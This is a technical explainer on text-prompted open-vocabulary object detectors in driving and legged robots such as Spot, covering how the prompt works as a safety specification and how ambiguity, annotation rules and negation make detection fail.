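# Text-prompted object detectors in driving and robotics: how the prompt acts as a safety specification, and how it fails

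## How a text-prompted detector works and why its prompt acts as a safety requirement

An open-vocabulary object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and written phrases and returns a box or pixel mask for each object the phrases name. It can detect objects from categories that had no boxes in its training data. Each phrase is a prompt, and the prompts for one image make up the query list. Robotics teams run these detectors on walking and wheeled robots, and researchers have tried them on recorded driving data.

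In a car or robot, the detector sends its detections to a planner, the software that chooses a path. If a text-prompted detector is the only component that can recognise a ladder, the planner takes precautions around ladders only when a phrase in the query list covers them. A short list of nouns then serves as the safety requirement that engineers would usually write out. Most measurements in this field come from research benchmarks, not deployed vehicles.

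### From a class list to a list of words

A conventional detector is closed-set, which means that its developers fix the categories before training. They pay annotators to draw boxes around thousands of examples, then train a network whose last layer has one output per class. nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, scores detectors on ten classes, including cars, pedestrians, traffic cones and barriers. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) point out in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that a detector trained on such a list has no output for an eleventh category. The nuScenes list leaves out police vehicles, so the benchmark penalises a well-placed box on a police car. Adding the class would require new labels and retraining.

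An open-vocabulary detector replaces that last layer. Sapkota and Karkee (2026), in *YOLOE-26*, describe the change in one recent model. In place of fixed class outputs, the network produces an embedding for each location in the image, that is, a list of numbers that represents what is there. A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding of the same length, and the model compares the two. To add a class, the user adds a phrase. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, accordingly write the detector as a function of two inputs:

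$$D(I, p) = \{(b_j, s_j, \ell_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $p$ is the prompt, and each of the $M$ detections consists of a box $b_j$, a confidence score $s_j$ and a text label $\ell_j$. The prompt and the image are both inputs, so changing either can change the output.

The source of a category's meaning also changes. In a closed-set detector, "barrier" means whatever the annotators boxed under that name, and thousands of examples fix the boundary. In an open-vocabulary detector, the boundary comes from images and text that somebody else used to train the model, and the team that types the word may never have looked at them. In an early version of Deniz and Koçyiğit's system, the prompt "person" also picked out people on advertising billboards, so they switched to "pedestrian" to get the road users they wanted, without retraining anything. Being able to change categories this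 easily is the main attraction of these models, but it also means that editing one word can change what a vehicle's perception system reports.

### The steps from image to detection

The first component is the text encoder, which many detectors take from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Since the phrase does not depend on the camera, the system can encode it once at start-up and reuse the result. *YOLOE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also folds the text embeddings into the weights of the last layer, so that the running network has exactly the same structure as a closed-set one. Ultralytics, the company that distributes the model, warns developers on its YOLOE documentation page that an exported model accepts no new prompts, and that changing the classes means exporting again from the original file. On a deployed robot,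 then, the query list may be stored in the network only as numbers, and a reviewer who wants the exact wording needs a separate record of it.

The image encoder then turns the camera frame into features at several scales, and the network proposes a candidate box at each of many positions. Every candidate has its own embedding $f$. The model compares $f$ with the prompt embedding $t$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A typical scoring formula stretches and shifts that similarity, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

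$$s = \sigma\big(a \cdot \cos(f, t) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Training sets the scale $a$ and the offset $b$. In an invented example, the prompt is "ladder", $a = 20$ and $b = -6$. A ladder in plain view has a similarity of 0.28, which gives $20 \times 0.28 - 6 = -0.4$ and a score of 0.40. A second ladder, half hidden behind a pallet, has a similarity of 0.20 and a score of 0.12.

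The system then discards any candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the visible ladder and drops the other one. But if the visible ladder's similarity fell just from 0.28 to 0.25, its score would fall to 0.27 and the system would discard it too. Rewording the prompt can be enough to push a score below the threshold. Thakur and Singhal show a box around someone at a food truck that passes the threshold under "person" and fails it under "human".

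The scoring formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.40 means a 40 percent chance that the object is there. When users prompt YOLOE with an example image instead of text, Ultralytics finds that the boxes are correct more often than their scores suggest. With image prompts, a threshold of 0.25 also misses 44 to 55 percent of the further instances that the newest version finds at 0.05. The default for text prompts remains 0.25. The choice of threshold also affects some road users more than others. Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 on the nuScenes validation data, which roughly doubled the number of boxes, from 143,012 to 277,291. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by 0.067 for pedestrians but only 0.010 for cars. They could use such a low threshold because a later stage discards any mask that the laser scanner cannot confirm.

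Detectors often produce several candidate boxes for one object, so most finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. YOLOE does this across classes by default, which stops one object from appearing under two names but also lets a box for one prompt delete a box for another. Newer designs can omit this step. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train the network to output a single box per object.

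The remaining boxes or masks are in pixels, but a planner needs metres. Deniz and Koçyiğit get distances from LiDAR, a laser scanner. They take the laser points that fall inside a mask, discard those too far in front of or behind the rest, and report an object only if at least three points survive. This step can therefore drop a correct detection of a thin or distant object after the language model has run.

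### Precision, recall and average precision

A detector can miss real objects or report objects that are not there. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

Evaluators judge a detection by comparing its box with one an annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Boxes that coincide exactly score 1. If one slides sideways by a third of its width, the score drops to 0.5, the customary minimum for a match.

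Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number. The evaluator ranks all detections by score, moves the threshold down the ranking, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Under AP50, a box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. The main AP on COCO and LVIS, two standard collections of everyday photographs, also averages over stricter overlap thresholds, so an AP of 40 does not mean that the detector misses 60 percent of objects. nuScenes uses the distance between object centres on the ground instead of box overlap.

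AP is reasonable for ranking models but doesn't work well for judging a hazard detector, because it averages over every threshold and a robot runs at only one. Two detectors with the same AP can miss different numbers of pedestrians at that threshold. Recall at the operating threshold, measured separately for each hazard, is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, though research papers seldom lead with it.

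### Where the text meets the image

Detectors differ in how early the words get to influence the processing of the image, and several later failures depend on this.

An alignment-based detector processes text and image separately until it compares them at the end. OWLv2 works this way, and *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) describes it as dense matching of image regions to text. YOLOE does too, and according to *HDINO* (2026), its text embeddings serve only as classifier weights. For $N$ candidates and $C$ prompts, a single matrix product gives the scores as an $N \times C$ table with one column per phrase. The candidate boxes do not depend on the words. The score for "ladder" also does not depend on whether "cart" is in the list, at least until the detector removes duplicates. Each added phrase takes little extra time. On a CPU, Ultralytics measured a pass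 19 percent slower with 1,203 classes than with 80, and 89 percent slower with 4,585.

A fusion-based detector mixes the two streams before it scores any box. In Grounding DINO, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, introduced, the process runs as follows:

1. The system joins all the category names into one text of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and encodes it. An image encoder processes the picture in parallel.
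2. Six "feature enhancer" layers pass information in both directions, so that the image features already carry traces of the words.
3. The model compares more than 10,000 image positions with the text and keeps the 900 that match best. Only these can become detections.
4. Six decoder layers refine the 900 candidates, consulting image and text again in each layer.
5. The model scores each candidate against each token of the text.

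The words therefore help choose which parts of the image the model considers, as well as naming the boxes. Joining names into one text could also let unrelated names affect each other, so Liu and colleagues block attention between them while the model extracts features from the words. Even so, the image features later take in information from the whole text, and every name competes for the same 900 places. With a few dozen objects in view, that competition is probably mild. Still, a test of one prompt in a fusion-based detector shows only how that prompt works within the particular list tested.

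Fusion can improve the match between words and regions, but it slows detection, and *WeDetect* (2025) gives this as a reason for dropping it. In the aerial-imagery comparison, YOLO-World ran about sixteen times as fast as Grounding DINO.

Some models fall between the two designs. YOLO-World encodes its text in advance but uses the result both in the middle of the network and in the final matching (*Ref-YOLO-World*, 2026). SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model, fuses text and image deeply but takes only one short noun phrase per query. It also produces a separate score for whether the named thing is in the image at all (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). Because each phrase is its own query, phrases do not interfere with each other inside the network, but each hazard added to the list requires more computation.

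| Family | Introduced | Where text influences the result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 2023 | Image features, choice of candidates, final score | Boxes |
| OWLv2 | 2023 | Final score only | Boxes |
| YOLO-World | 2024 | Image features and final score | Boxes |
| YOLOE | 2025 | Final score only | Boxes and masks |
| SAM 3 | 2025 | Image features, candidates and final score, one phrase at a time | Boxes and masks |

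The newest members of these families are YOLOE-26, from 2026, and Meta's *SAM 3.1*, which speeds up the tracking of many objects at once. Ultralytics lists a YOLOE-27 as "coming soon". On LVIS, the largest YOLOE-26 reaches 40.6 AP with text prompts, against 27.4 for the small version of Grounding DINO. Carion and colleagues report 48.8 for SAM 3, but for masks, not boxes. A more recent research model, *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses rich descriptions during training and only light text matching when it runs. Other work has multimodal language models generate the box coordinates, an approach that *OVEarth-Bench* (2026) includes in its tests.

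### Spot: from a hazard to a changed step

Spot, a commercial four-legged inspection robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, uses a text-prompted detector while it walks. It also builds a 3D map from the depth data of five stereo cameras and uses the map to work out where it can put its feet. McDonald and Yu, two engineers on the Spot team, explain that thin wires get smoothed out of this map and glass doors hardly register. A wheeled cart does appear, but its shape resembles a stable platform, and if Spot steps on it, the cart rolls and the robot falls. A ladder also appears, but Spot can't tell from geometry alone that it should avoid walking under it.

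The team tried several large pre-trained vision models and chose an open-set (also called open-vocabulary) detector, which accepts either a short text or an example image as its prompt. In November 2024, techyes' *Boston Dynamics' Spot can now avoid tripping on wires* (2024) reported the resulting software update, which let the robot recognise and avoid wires, ladders and rolling carts. McDonald and Yu don't name the model or give a miss rate, but they do describe a trade-off in tuning it. The robot gets stuck if there are too many false alarms or it responds to them too strictly, but it may still run into the hazard if its response is too lenient.

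Boston Dynamics' developer documentation, *Hazard Avoidance*, describes how detections affect a robot's movement. An application sends the robot an "observation" that gives the hazard's location and shape, a likelihood from 0 to 1, and one of seven types, which determines the robot's behaviour. One type forbids any part of the robot's body from passing over the area, even when a human operator is steering. Another forbids only footsteps there, and a weaker one adds a penalty to the route. The observation may also include a label such as "wires" or "spill", which is for debugging and does not affect the robot's behaviour.

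A cart, for example, is a hazard because it rolls under the robot's weight. Someone turns that hazard into a phrase, perhaps "cart", and the detector finds a region that scores above the threshold. Depth data places the region on the map. The application assigns it the type that forbids crossing, and the route changes. Observations expire, so the application has to keep sending them, ideally two to ten times a second, for as long as the cart is there.

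The prompt's wording affects only detection. A separate table then maps each phrase to a type, and this table can be wrong even when the detector is right. Boston Dynamics gives the example of wires on the floor, which the robot may step over but not on, and dangling wires, which it must not pass under. A detector with the single prompt "wire" returns the same label for both. Someone has to separate them by height or with a second phrase, or apply the stricter rule to every wire and accept more blocked paths.

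A missed cart is the worse failure because the detector's output is then the same as for an empty corridor. The planner falls back on the geometric map, where the cart looks like a place to stand. The prompt acts as a safety requirement because the robot's protection against this hazard depends on the word "cart". As a requirement it is badly incomplete. It names the object but doesn't specify at what distance the robot must detect a cart, in what light, how often it may fail, or whether a hand truck counts, all of which an engineer would want to specify.

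Boston Dynamics states that the hazard service "is not a safety system", meaning that customers should not rely on it to protect people. This is a fair description of a component with no published failure rate. But the detector still affects where the robot walks, because the robot changes its path for a ladder only if the ladder is detected.

### Direct and indirect uses

Spot's detector directly affects safety because its output changes the robot's motion within moments. Other robots use the same technology to find a goal, where a miss is usually less serious. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), a wheeled robot with SAM 3 as its detector searched a cluttered laboratory for objects such as a tray of fruit and succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) used Grounding DINO in a simulated room and detected three of five targets.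 A robot that misses the tray fails its errand, but one that missed carts at the same rate would fall over. The prompts can also change with the job, as on the four-legged inspection robot in *SAFARI* (2026), which has a different set for each scenario. Testing the detector at one site then gives little indication of how well it will work at the next.

There is less evidence from driving, and it comes from recordings. Deniz and Koçyiğit query SAM 3 with thirteen prompts on six cameras, and it gives 84 percent of the annotated objects in range a correctly named mask. When they turn those masks into 3D boxes, the system scores a mean AP of 0.298, half the 0.596 of a detector trained on labelled laser data. Processing 6,019 recorded moments takes about an hour on a data-centre GPU, or roughly 0.6 seconds each. The moments are half a second apart, so the system is too slow for a moving car. In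 *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), who work at the robotaxi company Zoox, also list computing demands as an obstacle to deployment, along with hallucination, the reporting of things that are not there.

Prompts can influence a conventional detector too. In a second experiment, Deniz and Koçyiğit used SAM 3 to check the laser-based detector's boxes. They multiplied the score of any box that no SAM 3 mask overlapped by 0.6, and mean AP rose from 0.596 to 0.630. But the box around a real pedestrian also loses 40 percent of its score if the prompt fails to pick that person out. A score of 0.45 would drop to 0.27, below a threshold of 0.3.

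Indirect uses of prompts are easier to overlook. Engineers can search recorded drives by phrase for rare scenes, and any scene the phrase fails to retrieve stays out of the test set. They can also use an open-vocabulary detector to label training data. Ultralytics recommends doing this with YOLOE, having people review the labels, and then training a fast closed-set model on them. Carion and colleagues labelled data this way on a very large scale to train SAM 3. One model proposed noun phrases for an image, another drew the masks, and human or AI checkers judged whether the masks were good and covered every instance of the phrase. A fully automatic version produced 1.4 billion masks. The completeness check applies to one phrase at a time, so it cannot catch an object that has no proposed phrase. Detector training ordinarily treats unlabelled objects as background, so if the labelling prompts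 omit an object, a closed-set detector trained on those labels can learn to ignore it, even though that detector uses no prompts.

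## What a prompt leaves unsaid: ambiguity, attributes and negation

A short phrase like "cart" rarely settles whether a hand truck is included. Everyday nouns have several meanings and unclear boundaries, and people rely on context to interpret them. A detector has only the phrase, the image and the associations it learned in training. Carion and colleagues call SAM 3's task "intrinsically ambiguous". The makers of a closed-set dataset face the same difficulty, but they can choose a small vocabulary and define each class.

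### Kinds of ambiguity

Some words have several senses. "Mouse" can mean a device or an animal, which matters for a household robot that has to keep clear of pets, and a "crane" beside a road can be a machine or a bird. The rest of the image often makes the sense obvious, but some labels barely identify an object. Choi and Greer (2025), in *Beyond General Prompts*, ran OWLv2 on a driving dataset whose label for stop signs is just "stop". With that word as the prompt, AP was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fuller phrase, chosen by a program from 25 candidates, raised it to 0.38. A person would guess what "stop" meant from nearby labels such as "speed limit" and "red light", but OWLv2 scores each phrase separately, so it can't use those labels.

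Adjectives such as "large" are vague. A designer might write "large debris" so that a car brakes for a tyre and not for a paper cup, but the word doesn't specify a size, and a brick too small to matter to a lorry will stop a delivery robot. Apparent size in the image is also unreliable, because a nearby cup can cover more pixels than a distant tyre. For the video part of SAM 3's training data, Carion and colleagues had annotators remove phrases with unclear size words and phrases for actions that might change during the clip. "Large debris" and "person crossing the road" resemble the removed phrases. A system with depth data can measure an object in metres after detecting it, which is more dependable than relying on the adjective.

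A prompt can also leave an object's boundaries unclear. A "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and a "truck" may or may not include its trailer, which changes how much space the planner keeps free. Blur and occlusion add to the problem by hiding where an object ends. When objects form a group, SAM 3 tends to return a mask for each member and another for the whole group, so a row of six barriers can come out as seven objects. For counting tests, Carion and colleagues had to delete masks that lay largely inside or over others, and accuracy on one test rose from 84.8 to 94.0 percent.

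A word can also name a category at the wrong level of generality. On a building site, OWLv2 with the prompt "goggles" also boxes sunglasses, which don't protect against flying chips. Changing the prompt to "safety goggles" raised AP from 0.26 to 0.54. With broader words, the worry is that the detector will miss objects the user meant to include. SAM 3's training labels count every canoe as a "boat", so "vehicle" ought to include trucks and trams, but whether it includes a forklift or a mobility scooter depends on those labels. The next section gives Thakur and Singhal's scores for broad prompts of this kind.

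Choi and Greer tried to automate the choice of a less ambiguous phrase. A language model lists candidates, and a program prefers those that are close in meaning to the target's name and far from the names of things that people confuse with it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \cos(t, T) - \max_{c} \cos(t, c)$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of a candidate phrase, $T$ is the embedding of the target's name, and $c$ runs over phrases for confusable classes such as "sunglasses". This formula picked "safety goggles". A variant that subtracts the average similarity instead of the largest picked "swimming goggles", which is also far from "sunglasses" but is the wrong equipment. Its AP was only 0.36. For stop signs, the variant did better than the formula, with an AP of 0.38 against 0.30. So the team still needs labelled images to find which phrase works. The program only compares phrases with each other and has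 no information about the site's safety rules.

### How far people agree about a phrase

Three annotators independently drew masks for the phrases in SA-Co/Gold, the test set that Carion and colleagues built for SAM 3, without seeing the model's output. The evaluators compare a model's masks with all three annotators' masks and keep the best match, so that a model does not lose points for choosing one valid reading over another. The annotations also show how well people agree with each other.

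The score has two parts. The first, pmF₁, measures how well the masks match when the object is present. It combines precision and recall and averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), measures agreement on whether the object is in the image at all, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The final score multiplies them:

$$\text{cgF}_1 = 100 \times \text{pmF}_1 \times \text{MCC}$$

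Human annotators scored 76.2 against each other when the evaluators compared the two most similar annotations for each item, but 55.5 when they compared two chosen at random. Some of that drop comes from differences in mask outlines, which lower the score at the strictest overlap thresholds. But the MCC also fell, from 0.99 to 0.87, which means that trained annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the named thing was there. They disagreed about whether "Jeep" applied to a vehicle and about how many instances of "house" a picture contained. Video from smart glasses, which is closer to what a moving robot records, showed a similar drop, from 73.5 to 53.4.

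SAM 3 scores 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold when its output is compared with whichever of three annotations it matches best. People score 72.8 under the same rule, so the model agrees with people less well than they agree with each other. The test set is easier than real use in one respect, because annotators could normally mark a phrase as ambiguous instead of guessing. The phrases for absent but easily confused objects have a single annotation each, and the researchers estimated human agreement on them from a further sample of about a thousand per domain.

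An evaluation that accepts several readings of a prompt is fair to the model, but a vehicle needs the reading its designer intended. If one annotator includes the trailer in "truck" and another leaves it out, the evaluation counts either as correct. A safety engineer therefore can't tell from a high score which of the two the planner will receive.

Ambiguity also affects training. If half the annotators read a phrase one way and half the other way, the model minimises its training loss by giving each reading a score of 0.5. Carion and colleagues found that a model trained without a correction for this returned conflicting, overlapping masks. They therefore train two output modules in parallel and update only the one whose output is closer to the annotation, so that each module specialises in one reading. A classifier then picks which module to use. This removed 15 percent of the overlapping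 instances. The classifier picks the reading most likely to match the training annotations, which may not be the one a particular robot needs.

### A category name and an annotation policy

Each class name in a driving dataset is an ordinary word that stands for a set of labelling rules. In *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023) compared the boxes drawn by pretrained detectors with the labels in nuImages, an image dataset from the makers of nuScenes. The nuImages annotators label a truck's cab separately from its trailer and include the rider in the box for a bicycle. The pretrained models put one box around the whole truck and left the rider out of the bicycle's box. The ordinary meanings of "truck" and "bicycle" allow either way of drawing the boxes.

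The mismatch affects test scores as well as driving. If a truck seen from the side has a 6-metre cab and a 12-metre trailer of the same height, a box around the whole truck has an IoU of 6/18, or 0.33, with the annotated cab. The evaluator therefore counts a sensible detection as an error. A planner designed for "bicycle" boxes that include the rider will underestimate the height of the obstacle if the box covers only the bicycle. If "person" is also in the query list, the planner may treat the rider as a fast-moving pedestrian.

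Human annotators learn these rules from written instructions. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) reports that such instructions usually contain definitions, synonyms, borderline cases, and pictures of typical and unusual examples, such as a motorbike with three wheels. The people in charge of the dataset revise the instructions repeatedly as annotators bring them confusing cases. The instructions also list exclusions, some of them unrelated to appearance. One dataset's annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, a rule that the prompt "car" cannot convey. Chang and colleagues asked for the instructions behind COCO and two other well-known datasets but could not get them. Anyone who tests a detector on those datasets has to infer the rules from the boxes.

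Madan and colleagues then gave detectors some of the help that annotators get, and measured mean AP (0 to 100) over 18 nuImages classes. GLIP, a fusion-based detector, scored 17.0 with the class names alone and only 17.2 with synonyms added from the instructions. MQ-GLIP, a variant that also accepts example images, scored 17.0 with text, 14.1 with images, and 21.4 with both. The benchmark supplied ten examples per class.

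Longer descriptions helped some classes much more than others. Descriptions that GPT-4o wrote from the example images raised AP from 3.6 to 15.3 for "pushable-pullable", the nuImages name for carts, wheelbarrows and similar objects. AP for "debris" did not improve, perhaps because objects in that class don't look alike. AP also depended on which example images the detector trained on. For strollers, it was 13.1 with five randomly chosen images and 18.5 with five in which the stroller was large and unobstructed.

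These numbers are now old, and by 2024 the winner of a competition on the same benchmark had already reached 45.4 with an undisclosed method. But the gap between a label and its intended meaning remains a problem for newer detectors. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) extends the approach to 100 mostly specialised datasets. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for these datasets, modelled on those for nuImages, including how to tell similar classes apart. On this collection, Carion and colleagues measured 15.2 AP for SAM 3 with the original labels as prompts, slightly below the 15.7 of the much older Grounding DINO. SAM 3 reached 36.5 after training on ten examples per class and 61.6 after training on the full training sets. On the industrial datasets, ten examples per class raised its score from 9.0 to 40.4.

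Part of that gain must come from adapting to unfamiliar images rather than learning what the labels mean, and the test cannot separate the two. Still, SAM 3 scores many times higher than Grounding DINO on ordinary noun phrases and has no advantage on these labels until it is given examples. For a vehicle, the examples are therefore part of the definition. Once a team has trained on them, what the detector counts as a "barrier" depends on the phrase, the examples and the new weights together, and a review of the query list alone would miss most of that definition.

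An example image used without training is also ambiguous, since a picture of a dog could stand for all dogs or only for that breed. Combining the picture with a phrase removes much of this ambiguity, and in Carion and colleagues' tests it raised SAM 3's mask-matching score from 66.4 to 74.6. However, the example in those tests was a correct box taken from the test image itself, which a moving robot would not have.

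Negative examples, such as a pair of sunglasses marked "not this", are so far an unreliable way to convey an annotator's exclusions. *CASE* (2026) tests them with images from two public datasets. Given only positive examples, SAM 3 often included objects that should have been excluded. Simply adding negative examples gave unstable results and could suppress valid targets along with the distractors, so a designer who excludes sunglasses this way might also lose some of the safety goggles. A purpose-built method gave more consistent masks, though it still struggled where the distinction was a subtle colour or material.

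### Attributes and relations

Designers often try to narrow a phrase by adding a condition, such as "yellow school bus" or "person on a ladder". The detector then has to connect the condition to the right object. One part of SA-Co/Gold tests this by changing a single word, so that "pink rose" becomes "red rose" or "pink flamingo". SAM 3 scores 54.9 on this part, while people score 80.2. This 25-point gap is larger than the 19-point gap on the whole test set. Part of it comes from judging whether the described object is present, where SAM 3 has an MCC of 0.76 and people have 0.95.

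FG-OVD, an earlier benchmark, has a similar design. Each object comes with one true caption and several false ones that differ slightly, for example in colour or material, and the detector has to score the true one highest. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts*, object that this design requires new captions for every image, and they instead wrote one fixed description for each of 719 types of car and retail product. They found that existing detectors match single words, not whole captions. One description of a snack packet mentioned a line of small text, and the word "text" alone produced boxes around the printing on other products. Similarly, the prompt "truck with a ladder on its roof" could return every ladder in view.

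A likely cause is the way detectors summarise text. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text encoder turns each of the $n$ words into a vector $h_i$ and then takes the average:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

"Truck towing a car" and "car towing a truck" contain the same words, so averaging a fixed vector for each word gives the same result for both. Real encoders take word order into account and could tell the two apart, but their training rarely requires it. A model like CLIP learns to pick the right caption for a picture out of a batch of captions that mostly describe other scenes. The words "truck" and "car" are nearly always enough to identify the right caption, because the reversed one is almost never in the batch.

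*Described object detection*, a task and benchmark usually shortened to D³, tests longer phrases. It has 422 descriptions, and the detector must find every object that fits a description, which may be none. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, list mean AP by the length of the description:

| Detector | Where text meets image | 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–9 words | 10 or more |
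|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT (large) | Final score only | 20.7 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GLIP (tiny) | Fusion | 22.4 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| Grounding DINO (base) | Fusion | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (3B) | Multimodal language model | 18.2 | 20.7 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, loses more than half its AP once a description goes beyond three words. The fusion-based detectors' AP holds steady for descriptions of up to six words and then declines. OWL-ViT's earlier drop is consistent with its design, which compares each image region with one summary of the whole phrase, but the models also had different training data.

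SAM 3 avoids the problem by limiting prompts to short noun phrases, which, according to *SAM3-I* (2025), excludes expressions with several conditions. Models that contain a full language model handle such expressions better. *Qwen3-VL-Seg* (2026) compares its model with SAM 3 on RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, collections of phrases that each refer to one object in a photograph. On one test split of each, its model scored 70.8 for mask overlap on RefCOCO+ and 78.1 on RefCOCOg, compared with 63.4 and 74.0 for SAM 3.

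Results on these collections can make a detector look safer than it is. Grounding DINO puts its box on the right object for 76 to 93 percent of the phrases, depending on the collection, but every phrase describes something in the picture. Most of the time, most of a robot's prompts describe things that are not in view.

### Negation

Negation is the clearest case of a condition that detectors ignore. A site-inspection robot might be given the prompt "person without a helmet", and its detector may box the people who are wearing helmets. Kang and colleagues call this affirmative bias and trace it partly to training data, because captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. Negation words make up about 0.08 percent of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, and 0.04 percent of the Flickr30k captions. They also found that detectors give little attention to the word "not" when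 processing a phrase.

In the averaging model above, "not" changes a prompt's embedding only slightly. In the invented prompt "person on the ladder not moving", it is one of six words and contributes a sixth of the average. The other five are the same as in "person on the ladder moving", so the two embeddings lie close together.

Ordinary AP can hide this failure. OVDEval, a detection benchmark with a section on negation, includes contradictory pairs such as "black dog" and "dog that is not black". A detector that returns the same box for both still gets credit for the true phrase. A stricter measure removes overlapping boxes across the two phrases before scoring, so in effect the box counts for only one of them. Grounding DINO's AP falls from 54.0 to 36.8 on this measure. Its false positive rate, which reflects how often it fails to reject a description that fits nothing, is 63.2 percent.

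D³ shows the same discrepancy. Of its 422 descriptions, 106 concern the absence of something. Grounding DINO has a slightly higher AP on these (22.5) than on the other 316 (20.1), yet its false positive rate on the benchmark is 67.2 percent. If a detector ignores "without a hat" and boxes everyone, most of its boxes will still be correct when most people in the picture are bareheaded, which may explain how it can have both the higher AP and the high false positive rate. A team that looked only at AP would conclude that negation was no harder than the other descriptions.

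NegBench tests how models handle negation. For each image, the model has to choose the most accurate of four captions, some of which say that an object is absent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Kang and colleagues list 16.3 percent for the original CLIP and measured 21.7 percent for Grounding DINO. Scores below chance suggest that the models favor the false captions, probably because those captions contain the right nouns.

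Training on more negation helps somewhat. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o look at a marked object, list attributes it had and attributes it lacked, and write one true and one false caption containing a negation. This produced 91,110 captions for 23,876 images. They also changed the text processing so that "not" and the word it modifies become a single unit, in which "not" counts double. In the ladder example, if the parser groups the phrase into three units, the share of "not" rises from 0.17 to 0.22. After training, Grounding DINO's false positive rate on OVDEval fell from 63.2 to 44.1 percent, and its strict AP rose from 36.8 to 47.6. The improvement on D³ was smaller. A version trained on part of the data reduced the false positive rate only from 67.2 to 63.3 percent.

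Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *Mastering Negation*. For each object, they collected true and false descriptions of its colour, position and state, with and without negation, and trained the model to distinguish opposites such as "red" and "not red". Average precision rose by up to 5.7 points on descriptions with negation and by up to 4.4 on ordinary ones, so training on negation seems to help with ordinary descriptions too. However, each source photograph had only one annotated object, whereas a detector on a building site has to tell workers with helmets from workers without them among many people.

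Even a detector that understood "without" perfectly would have trouble when an image doesn't clearly show whether something is missing. Kang and colleagues checked 1,000 of their caption pairs and found 23 errors, mostly in cases that were hard to judge by eye, such as skin-coloured gloves that looked like bare hands. If a pillar hides someone's head, the detector can't see whether they are wearing a helmet, and the prompt gives it no way to return "cannot tell".

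### Detecting the parts and computing the relation

The alternative is to prompt for "person" and "helmet" separately and use ordinary code to match helmets to people. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes such a system with closed-set detectors. One network finds faces, another finds helmets, and the program pairs them by their coordinates. It reports any unpaired face as a worker without a helmet. Choi and Greer's *Evaluating Cascaded Methods of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Detection and Association* (2024) applies the same idea with text prompts. Older monitoring systems, according to *Absence is Presence* (2026), used "with helmet" and "without helmet" as two separate trained classes. That avoids the language problem but requires labelled images for every kind of absence.

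Code can handle positions and counts in the same way. In *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026), a multimodal model locates each object without seeing the question. A fixed rule then compares the centre of the object's box with the centre of the image, or counts the boxes. Engineers can read the rule, and it always gives the same answer for the same boxes.

Detecting people and helmets separately also shows how each kind of error affects the warnings. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of people and 90 percent of the helmets they wear. Of 100 bareheaded workers, the system flags 95 and gives no warning for the 5 it misses. Of 100 workers with helmets, it finds 95 and needlessly flags nine or ten of them because it misses their helmets. The team can therefore set a low threshold for "person", so that the detector misses few people, and a higher one for "helmet", because a false helmet detection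 would suppress the warning for a bareheaded worker. A single prompt for "person without a helmet" has only one threshold and makes errors harder to trace.

When a relation needs both objects, the detector misses it if it misses either one. If the detector finds 95 percent of people and 80 percent of ladders, and the misses are independent, it finds both in only 76 percent of cases. Poor light affects both, so the misses are probably not independent, and the team has to measure the combined rate.

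Code that reports an absence needs care, because a missed object looks the same as an absent one. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which uses detectors to check pictures from image generators, first confirms that every named object is present. Otherwise, a statement such as "the horse is not behind the computer mouse" would pass if the detector failed to find the horse. Likewise, a robot's code should report "nobody on the ladder" only if it has found the ladder and has a clear view of it. If not, it should return "unknown", which the planner treats as occupied.

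With this approach, SAM 3 needs a separate query for each part, and someone has to write and test a rule for each relation. The rules can also fail because boxes in a flat image don't show depth. A helmet on a shelf behind a worker's head overlaps the head just as a worn one does, so telling them apart takes depth data. *NegT2IBench* uses estimated depth for the same reason. Towing and crossing happen over time, so the code has to follow objects through several frames.

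A language model, instead of an engineer, can split a complicated request into short noun phrases. In one of Carion and colleagues' experiments, a multimodal model did this, passed the phrases to SAM 3, inspected the masks and repeated the process until they looked right. On a benchmark of free-form descriptions, AP ranged from 32.8 to 45.3 depending on the language model used. The number of rounds varies with the image, so this method is hard to use in a control loop with a fixed deadline, though it could suit searching recorded drives.

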